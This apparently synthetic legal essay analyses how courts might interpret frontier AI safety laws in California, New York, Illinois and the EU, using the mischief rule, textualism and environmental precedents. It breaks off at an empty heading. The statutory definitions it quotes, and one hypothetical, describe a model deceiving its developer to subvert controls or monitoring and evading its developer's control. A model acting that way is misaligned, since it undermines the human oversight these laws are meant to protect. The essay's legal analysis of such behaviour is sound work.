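# Interpreting AI safety rules written to prevent harms that have never happened

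## What frontier AI safety laws require, and what their interpreter lacks

Frontier AI statutes impose safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The main examples come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. They require companies to assess risks, publish safety documents and report incidents, in large part to prevent disasters such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking computer networks unsupervised. No AI model has yet caused harm on the scale these laws describe, so judges, regulators and company lawyers have to apply them without a past disaster as a guide to their purpose.

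That is an unusual position, because most safety law follows accidents. The Titanic sank in 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and two years later an international convention required a place for everyone. An official who later had to decide whether some cheap float counted as a lifeboat place could ask whether it would have kept a passenger alive that night. A safety rule's incident history is the record of past accidents that shows what the rule aims to prevent. An interpreter can use it to reject readings that would let the same accident happen again or that would cover conduct unconnected to it.

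The legislators who wrote the AI laws were open about acting early. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), traced the state's law to a 2024 bill against harms that "many experts have warned of". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Concern about the future is a good reason to legislate, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether a particular test result or security lapse falls within the wording of the statute.

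### The four laws

The table gives the main terms. "Operations" are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough proxy for how capable the model will be.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Presumption above 10^25; the Commission can add others |
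| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risk, secure the model |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
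| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a financial-services office polices disclosure statements | Attorney General; the emergency agency polices disclosure statements | European Commission |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

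California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's full text, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

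Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document in which a company states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. Only large developers can incur the civil penalty, so a company with a very powerful model but little revenue has duties under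 the Act but can't be fined under it for breaching them.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's core definitions almost word for word, but a few differences could matter in a dispute. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services with power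 to write rules under the Act. California gave no agency a similar general power, and its Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting schemes.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly audit as the requirement that goes beyond the California and New York laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins with definitions and contains no legislative findings, whereas the legislatures in California and New York both began with findings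 about the dangers they had in mind.

The EU's AI Act is a far larger law that mostly concerns other uses of AI, but part of it covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed to qualify if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed duties for a separate class of "high-risk" AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes,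 but left the 10^25 presumption in place.

Article 55, reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", keep the models and their hardware secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The American laws require developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risk and then keep to that explanation, whereas Article 55 directly requires providers to mitigate risk.

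The maximum fines also differ. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, gives the European maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €500 million in turnover, both measures come to €15 million. A Californian company at the $500 million revenue threshold faces at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of its annual revenue.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as an incident

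The three state laws share one central definition, so a court in Albany will be reading almost the same sentence as a court in Sacramento. Catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from "a single incident". And in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

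- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Each part narrows the term. Sixty people injured in sixty separate incidents do not count, and neither does a model that escapes its developer's control with no prospect of serious damage. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm caused by the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

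A critical safety incident is the event that a developer has to report. The state laws recognise four:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

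Deception is the only entry on the list of critical safety incidents that can apply when nobody has come to harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and no one is injured, no state law treats the theft as a critical safety incident, however dangerous the model. SB 53 is inconsistent on this point. Its whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, has its own version of the list, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage. That version helps to identify which employees the chapter protects but does not change what a developer must report. AGORA's copy of the Act contains no explanation for the difference.

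To apply the deception entry, an official has to judge whether an act of deception shows materially *increased* catastrophic risk, which requires some view of how large the risk was before and what would raise it. Investigators of an air crash or a reactor fault can base that view on earlier failures, but frontier models have not caused a catastrophe that officials could learn from.

European law defines its central term, systemic risk, more loosely. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* presents alongside Article 55, describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread widely. The effect can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum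 number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, as reproduced on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page, gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples. The Act's test for a serious incident is also easier to meet than the American one, since a single death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property or the environment can be enough.

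### Duties that come before the harm

A precautionary duty is a legal duty to act against a harm before it has occurred, or before anyone has proved it likely. In an ordinary negligence case, someone has been hurt, and a court asks whether the defendant should have behaved differently. SB 53's penalties don't require an injury. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework. A company can therefore violate SB 53 even if its models hurt nobody, and a company whose model contributed to a disaster might have complied with SB 53 throughout, though it could still be liable under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. Courts interpreting a precautionary duty therefore lose a familiar method. They can't start from an actual injury and ask which precaution would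 have prevented it, so they must infer from the conduct what injury it could cause.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule draws a fixed line in advance, such as a speed limit, or the 15 days that SB 53 allows for an incident report. A standard describes the required conduct in general terms, such as driving at a "reasonable" speed or reporting "without undue delay", and leaves someone to judge in each case whether the conduct met it. Rules are easy to apply and to plan around, but a fixed threshold catches some harmless models, misses some dangerous ones, and lets a developer avoid the rule by staying just under it. Standards can be adapted to the facts of each case, but their application is hard to predict until many cases have been decided. People know roughly what reasonable driving is because courts have ruled on a great many crashes.

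The frontier AI statutes mostly use rules to set who has duties and by when. They use standards for questions about danger, such as whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "material", whether human oversight was "meaningful", and whether help with a weapon was "expert-level". The laws are therefore least precise on the questions that past incidents would help an interpreter answer, while the more precise provisions can be applied without that history. Some provisions combine a rule with a standard. New York's 72-hour deadline is a rule, but it can start running once the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

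The thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars would work as rules only after a catastrophe, when investigators could count casualties and add up losses. Beforehand, a developer can only forecast the harm. Two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it meets the thresholds, and no past event would show which team had judged better.

### Three situations an interpreter can be in

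How much the missing history matters depends on what has gone wrong so far. If there has been no incident, the interpreter has only the text, whatever reasons the legislature recorded, and expert forecasts. All the examples in the argument will be hypothetical, and each side will invent ones that support its reading.

Once lesser incidents occur, meaning real failures that fall short of the statutory scale, courts have some evidence to work with. A model that slips past its monitoring, or takes part in a computer break-in, gives a court an actual instance of conduct to compare with words such as "evading the control". The court can learn how the safeguard failed and how long it took anyone to notice, but not whether the same failure, with a stronger model or worse luck, would have killed fifty people. It would be a mistake to treat such an incident as proof that catastrophe is near or, because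 the outcome was mild, that the danger was imaginary. People may also come to assume that the law is mainly about the kinds of incident that happen to occur. An interpreter who reads the definitions to fit a run of computer break-ins could end up with a reading that works poorly for biological weapons.

A catastrophe as large as the statutes describe would put the interpreter back in the usual position, with casualties, an investigation and a mischief (the legal term for the problem a law is meant to remedy) that nobody could dispute.

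As of late 2026, AI has had only lesser incidents, including the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When the breach happened, only the Californian and European duties applied, and the European Commission could not yet impose fines.

The statutes will eventually produce their own incident history, but it will be incomplete. Three of the four state reporting categories apply only once harm has occurred, and two of those require a death or bodily injury, so developers need not report many of the near misses an interpreter would learn most from. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws. Outsiders will see anonymised, aggregated summaries, due each year from January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Officials may pass individual reports to other parts of government, but a lawyer advising a company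 on what "loss of control" means will have little more than the summaries to work from.

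## Finding a law's purpose when no accident prompted it

Common-law courts have a standard way of getting from a statute to its purpose. They call it the mischief rule, and it tells a judge to read a law in the light of the problem that led to it. The classic statement comes from *Heydon's Case*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1584 under one of Henry VIII's statutes on the dissolution of the monasteries. Bray (2021), in *The Mischief Rule*, puts the court's four questions in modern terms:

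1. What was the old law?
2. What was the defect in it?
3. What is the new law?
4. How does the new law connect to the defect in the old one?

The judge then chooses the reading that will "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy". A Tennessee court did this in 1902, when it had to decide whether a state law requiring railway engineers to brake for any "animal" on the track covered three domesticated geese. The judges remarked that if it did, trains would also have to stop for "snakes, frogs, and fishing worms". They held that the law did not cover geese, because the legislature had mainly been concerned about derailments.

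Bray, who teaches law at Notre Dame, separates a law's mischief from its purpose with the formula "Because of *a*, the action *b*, so that *c*." The mischief is *a*, the trouble that came first, and the purpose is *c*, the often much broader state of affairs the legislature hoped to reach. His example is *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a marital affair led to a prosecution under a federal chemical weapons law. Chief Justice John Roberts began his opinion with *Gassed*, John Singer Sargent's painting of the First World War, then read the law's sweeping definition of "chemical weapon" narrowly. Because of the gas attacks of that war, governments agreed to a treaty and Congress passed the statute, so that nobody would face such weapons again. A judge applying SB 53 could not point to the mischief in this way, because the harms the law is meant to prevent have never happened.

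### Where the four questions get stuck

Two of the questions are easy to answer for SB 53. Before it, the large developers had made only voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. The law turned much of that into a duty to publish, report and keep to a plan. It is harder to name the defect, and therefore to explain how the remedy addresses it.

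Bray accepts that a mischief can be "anticipated but entirely future", as when a legislature acts in spring against something it expects the following winter. But people who legislate against winter floods have usually seen a flood, and they know roughly how high the water comes and which houses it reaches. Bray also treats the mischief as a public fact, "observable in the world", and a forecast AI-assisted epidemic can't be observed. Two experts can describe it differently, and nobody can check either description against the event. The Tennessee court could leave out geese because it knew what derails trains, but a court that wants to leave some small AI mishap out of SB 53 doesn't know which small mishaps lead to large ones.

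*Heydon's Case* offers a partial way round this. It asks about the "mischief and defect" in the old law, so an interpreter can look for a gap in the law as well as for a disaster, and in 2025 there was an obvious gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. Companies knew things about their models that the state did not. On this account, which follows Bray's formula, the legislature passed SB 53 because developers kept most of the evidence about danger to themselves (the mischief), so that a catastrophe would be less likely and less of a surprise (the purpose).

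Secrecy gives the interpreter a concrete basis for reading the Act, because it explains why the Act makes companies publish and report. But it does little to show how bad an event has to be before the Act applies, which is where disputes are likely to arise.

### One sentence in three legal systems

Suppose a small group uses a frontier model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon, and the weapon kills twelve people. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The only one of SB 53's four reportable events that could fit is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

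The Act's wording naturally supports two readings of when such a risk materialises. On the narrow reading, it materialises only if the harm reaches the scale in the Act's definition, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over a billion dollars of damage, so the developer has nothing to report if the harm is smaller. On the wide reading, the risk materialises when the feared kind of attack takes place, and the developer must report whatever harm followed.

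A textualist judge would try to settle the question from the statute's words. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) describes the version that Justice Antonin Scalia promoted, in which the judge uses standard rules of semantics, definitions and grammar to find the meaning an ordinary person would have understood when the statute was enacted. Such a judge would notice that the neighbouring entry on the list covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" with no minimum number of victims. The drafters knew how to make a single death reportable and did not do so for weapons, which favours the narrow reading. SB 53 is a state law, so California's courts make the final decision on its meaning, but federal textualism would govern if Congress passed a similarly worded law.

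California's courts also start with the law's words. If the words reasonably allow more than one meaning, the courts consult outside aids, including the legislative history and the "evils to be remedied". The sentence about materialisation probably does allow more than one meaning, so the lawyers could then use the legislative history.

A New York judge applying the RAISE Act's matching wording might consult the file sooner. Bray lists New York among the states that have codified the mischief rule, in a provision that says courts "should consider the mischief sought to be remedied". The sentence he quotes doesn't require courts to find an ambiguity first. Bray thinks they should consider the mischief before looking for ambiguity, since a reader who doesn't know the problem may not notice that a word is ambiguous. He addressed this argument to his "fellow textualists" in a blog post, The Volokh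 Conspiracy's *The Mischief Rule*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union goes further and reads a provision's wording, its context and the legislation's objectives together from the start. It also uses recitals as aids, although a recital cannot override an article. The court would have little trouble with the twelve deaths, since one death can be enough for a serious incident under the AI Act. It would need the objectives to interpret an open-ended term like "systemic risk", where the recitals' examples of harm partly replace a past disaster as evidence of the law's purpose.

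### What can stand in for an accident

Once a Californian court has found the sentence ambiguous, it needs evidence of the harm the legislature meant to prevent. The best evidence is what the legislature enacted. Francis Bacon said that preambles set up the mark at which the body of the law aims, and modern legislative findings serve the same purpose. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also describe a need to alert policymakers and the public to risks and harms from the most advanced systems, while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier from the burden. That gives the wide reading some support, though findings this general rarely decide a case. A judge in Illinois, which enacted no findings, has weaker evidence of purpose to start with.

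The recitals of the EU AI Act deserve similar weight. Legislators adopted them together with the articles, and the recitals are longer and more specific than anything in the American statutes.

The next source to consult is expert reports, which can describe the problem without any legislator's gloss on what the bill means. Bray points out that English courts used the findings of official reports to identify the mischief a law addressed, even during the many years when they refused to read parliamentary debates. The California Report appeared on June 17, 2025, about three months before SB 53 became law. In it, Bommasani and colleagues defended acting on a forecast, writing that evidence-based policy includes "not only observed harms but also prediction", drawn from modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are.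 They also wrote that the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", which limits its value as evidence of SB 53's purpose.

The report is most useful where a lawyer can trace a recommendation into the statute's text. The working group urged policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. SB 53's exclusion of publicly available information follows the same idea, so a dispute about that exclusion should start from the report. The report is a poor guide on outside audits, because the working group stressed independent evaluation but the legislature removed the bill's audit requirement before passing it.

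Later commentary is weaker evidence of purpose still, even when it is well informed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. They include a co-lead and a lead writer of the California Report, so they know the thinking behind the approach. But they published in November 2026, so no legislator could have relied on their account when voting.

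One advantage of committee analyses is that members had them before the vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained on September 11, 2025 that incident reporting should allow people to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". This supports the wide reading, since an attack that kills twelve people may be a warning of a larger one. But the analysis should be read with caution, because its example of a critical incident is the detection that a model "helped develop a bioweapon". Under the bill's definition, which a court would have to follow, that detection would not be a critical safety incident unless somebody had already come to harm. Staff wrote the analysis within days of heavy amendments, which may be why the example doesn't match the definition.

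### What the drafts reveal

Rejected drafts are usually weak evidence of a law's purpose, because legislators may drop words when they dislike the idea, think the words unnecessary, or need one more vote. SB 53 is a better case than most because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis of July 16 sets out the earlier definitions, and the September analysis gives a reason for changing them.

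| | July 2025 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
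| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Reportable | Reportable |
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Where the harm must come from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks in "catastrophic risk" | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |

The committee wrote in September that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and that one change reduced some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". The July draft had made the theft of a dangerous model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt, but the legislature took that out. The Act's purpose should therefore not be used to argue that such a theft is still reportable.

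The drafts are less useful for the twelve deaths. The wording about materialisation did not change between July and September, and the compromise over harmless incidents doesn't count against reporting the deaths, because they are actual harm. While some changes narrowed the bill, halving the casualty figure broadened it by bringing more risks within the definition.

Quoting the bill's supporters can also mislead, because they may be describing an earlier draft. Wiener's press release about the July bill gave "model-enabled CBRN threats, major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under the law that passed, a threat that has hurt nobody is generally not reportable.

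Governors' statements come last. In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" but objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He also criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models. The message is one official's opinion of a bill other than SB 53, so a court can learn more by comparing the two bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains neither rule, so a judge who found them implied in its general aims would be enacting part of the bill that Newsom vetoed.

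A signing statement is even weaker evidence of what the legislature meant, because the governor writes it after the legislators have voted. Governor Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act lacked specificity matters mainly because the legislature then amended the Act.

### Three purposes that point different ways

Purposivists hold that a judge should read a statute so that it achieves what the legislature was trying to do. The American version owes most to Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose 1958 teaching materials told judges to presume a legislature of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". Hart and Sacks began with the mischief and inferred a general purpose from it. Bray objects that each step towards a more general purpose takes in more conduct, and nothing in the method determines where to stop. He adds that the mischief behind some modern statutes is so broad that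 it is hard to distinguish from a general purpose. A law against catastrophes that haven't happened may well be such a statute.

SB 53 has at least three purposes that its own history supports, and they lead to different conclusions about the twelve deaths. If the Act is meant to give the state evidence, the developer should report, since a real attack carried out with a model's help is about the best evidence there could be. If the aim is to avoid burdening developers, a borderline duty should be read narrowly. The aim of preventing mass casualties could support either conclusion. A report might help officials stop a worse attack, but one could also argue that an Act about *mass* casualties leaves smaller attacks to the police.

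For cases like this, Hart and Sacks suggested starting from applications of the statute that nobody disputes and reasoning by analogy. An interpreter can do that with invented examples. Everyone would agree that a model which escapes control and kills one person has caused a reportable incident. It seems odd that a weapon made with a model's help could kill twelve and not be reportable. But the textualist used the same comparison to reach the opposite result, treating the difference between the two entries as the legislature's choice rather than a gap it can't have wanted.

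It helps to state each purpose no more broadly than the documents do. The July analysis said that a revenue threshold would "avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the legislature later raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The recorded concern was mostly for small companies, and the legislature dealt with it by giving them fewer duties and no civil penalties. A developer with billions in revenue can't use that concern to justify not filing a report. The amendments also eased the law for large companies, for instance by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but those were specific concessions, and none of them changed the wording about materialisation.

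It also helps to ask what the individual provision is for. While the Act as a whole aims to prevent mass casualties, the committee gave the reporting section its own aim of catching harms before they grow. On that basis the wide reading seems better, but not by much, because failure to report can lead to a civil penalty and judges have long hesitated to stretch penal laws to the full extent of the mischief. Bray cites Chief Justice John Marshall's refusal to do so in 1820. A court could sensibly hold that the twelve deaths were reportable and still impose only a small penalty on a company that had read the sentence the other way in good faith.

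### The textualist objection

Scalia rejected this kind of exercise. Bray records that he treated the mischief rule as another name for purposivism and, in *Bond*, called the majority's approach "result-driven antitextualism". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court warned that judges who adjust old statutory terms by drawing on "extratextual sources and our own imaginations" risk amending laws that only legislators may amend.

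The warning about imagination applies especially to a law that no accident prompted. If a judge says that a lifeboat rule was about drowning, the judge can be wrong, but other people can check the claim against the sinking that led to the rule. There is no such event to check against when a judge says that SB 53 is about engineered pandemics, or about rogue software agents, and the judge is choosing one scenario from a long list. That choice may decide the case, and it will be hard to show that the judge had any reason for it other than the result.

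Textualists offer ordinary meaning as the alternative, and researchers have recently tried to measure it by asking people. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse ran five studies with 4,365 participants for *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023). They found that people consider what kind of text they are reading, and often take a term in a law to have a legal meaning instead of its everyday one. A survey asking the public what "catastrophic" means would therefore not show what the word means in SB 53, which supplies its own definition, as the public would expect.

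Surveys could be more useful for expressions that the Act leaves undefined, such as "loss of control". It would help to know, for example, if nine people in ten thought that a model which ignores one instruction is still under control. But people learn how to use words partly from cases they have met, and few have met an AI system out of control, so they would have to imagine one, as the judge does. There is also disagreement about whether surveys measure the right thing. Grove (2022), in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, argues that ordinary meaning can be a legal concept rather than simply an empirical fact. If so, a poll can inform a judge but can't prove the judge wrong. Nor can a survey of word meanings settle whether the Act's concern for evidence should outweigh its concern for burdens.

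Purposivists reply that judges can't avoid imagining. A judge deciding whether human oversight was "meaningful" will picture a case in which it was not, whether or not the opinion mentions it. Bray, though no purposivist, makes a similar point when he says that readers supply missing context by instinct. He quotes the legal scholar Thomas Merrill's remark that a textualist judge, with fewer sources to draw on, "has to become more imaginative". Purposivists therefore prefer the legislature's forecast, which exists in dated documents, to a judge's private one. Most judges seem to agree in practice. In a survey of 42 federal appeals judges that Bray discusses, all but four mentioned purpose as a proper tool, and the judges tended to describe it as the problem that gave rise to the statute.

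The strength of the reply depends on the documents. A California judge who relies on the findings, the September analysis and the change of wording since July has to explain how they support the ruling, and the losing side can point to any page the judge misread. An Illinois judge has no findings to rely on, and the sponsor's statement about preventing a catastrophe does not identify the catastrophe. A judge who decides which one was meant will be doing much of what Scalia objected to.

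## Deciding whether a harm is foreseeable or merely imaginable

Even when we know which catastrophes a legislature feared, we still have to decide whether a particular model could cause one. SB 53 applies only to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk extends to effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", but neither law attaches a probability to those words. A court may have to decide what they mean if California's Attorney General accuses a company of misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or if the European Commission asks a provider why its assessment left something out.

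Environmental lawyers have the most experience with this problem. In the 1970s, American judges began to rule on pollutants that might be harming people, although nobody could show that they were.

### Danger without a casualty

The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) concerned a plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota, that crushed iron ore and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres indistinguishable from a form of asbestos. Doctors knew that workers who breathed in a lot of asbestos got cancer more often, but not whether it was harmful to swallow a little in tap water, as the residents of Duluth did. After a trial with more than 100 witnesses, a judge closed the plant.

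The federal government could sue over water pollution that was "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The Eighth Circuit held that Congress had used "endangering" in a precautionary sense, which covers potential as well as actual harm. The judges could not say that harm was more likely than not, and they considered the probability of harm from the water low because there was no "history of past health harm". They still found "a reasonable medical concern", which was enough to order the company to stop the dumping, though they gave it time to comply.

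A year later, the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) depended on almost the same word. About 90 percent of American petrol then contained lead. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars emitted most of the lead in the air, but people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so researchers could not isolate the effect of petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency took this to mean "a significant risk of harm" and ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. The manufacturers argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm, but the court ruled against them by five votes to four.

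A three-judge panel first ruled for Ethyl and the other makers of lead additives, calling past events "the best (and only convincing) proof" of potential harm. Under that view, a law against unprecedented disasters could hardly ever apply. The full court set the decision aside. Ethyl then argued that the judges' own examples of danger, plagues and hurricanes, were things people knew from experience. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered in a footnote that a new kind of threat has not yet caused any disasters, and that Congress had "sought to spare us that communal experience". That footnote would be useful to anyone defending a broad reading of a frontier AI statute.

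The two decisions are less independent than they look. The Eighth Circuit borrowed its reading of "endanger" from Wright's dissent at the panel stage, and Wright then cited *Reserve Mining* in support when he wrote for the majority. Neither case binds a California court interpreting "foreseeable", but both are useful because the judges had to reason about the same gap in the evidence.

Ethyl also argued, as a fallback, that harm must at least be "probable". The D.C. Circuit rejected a fixed probability. It treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so people can be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser one. The court also rejected the company's argument that the word "will" in "will endanger" required extra certainty. SB 53 uses the same word when it refers to a risk that a developer's work "will materially contribute to"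 a catastrophe, and a developer who stresses it should expect the same answer.

Wright wrote that the agency could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". He also cited an earlier case in which the court thought the worst class of nuclear reactor accident was so unlikely that officials needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental study. The law can require a lower probability when the harm is more severe, but it still requires some probability.

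### One in a thousand and one in a billion

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court demanded more in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The government was defending an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to ELR's summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA had assumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry could prove otherwise.

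The statute allowed OSHA to set standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, concluded that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could regulate, and it had not done so. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene.

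Those figures don't mark a legal boundary, although people quote them as if they did. Under the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that contains them, the test is not "a mathematical straitjacket", and the two examples differ by a factor of a million. Only three of the nine Justices joined the part with the examples. The examples also describe the risk to one exposed person, while SB 53 is about a single event that hurts more than 50 people.

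The record also included an estimate from industry witnesses that existing exposures would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that comes to roughly one worker in 2,000, which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA could have built an argument on that estimate, but it had rejected this kind of calculation as unreliable. It lost because it had not found that the risk was significant, and Stevens expressed no view on whether the evidence could have supported the rule.

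His opinion also required OSHA to show that benzene "more likely than not" posed a significant risk, but not that any given worker would more likely than not fall ill. Under the same test, an official regulating AI would need to prove that a substantial chance of catastrophe probably exists, but not that a catastrophe is probable. That is still hard to do without past cases to count. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) makes a similar complaint about climate policy, where some important effects are hard to quantify.

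### What counts as contributing

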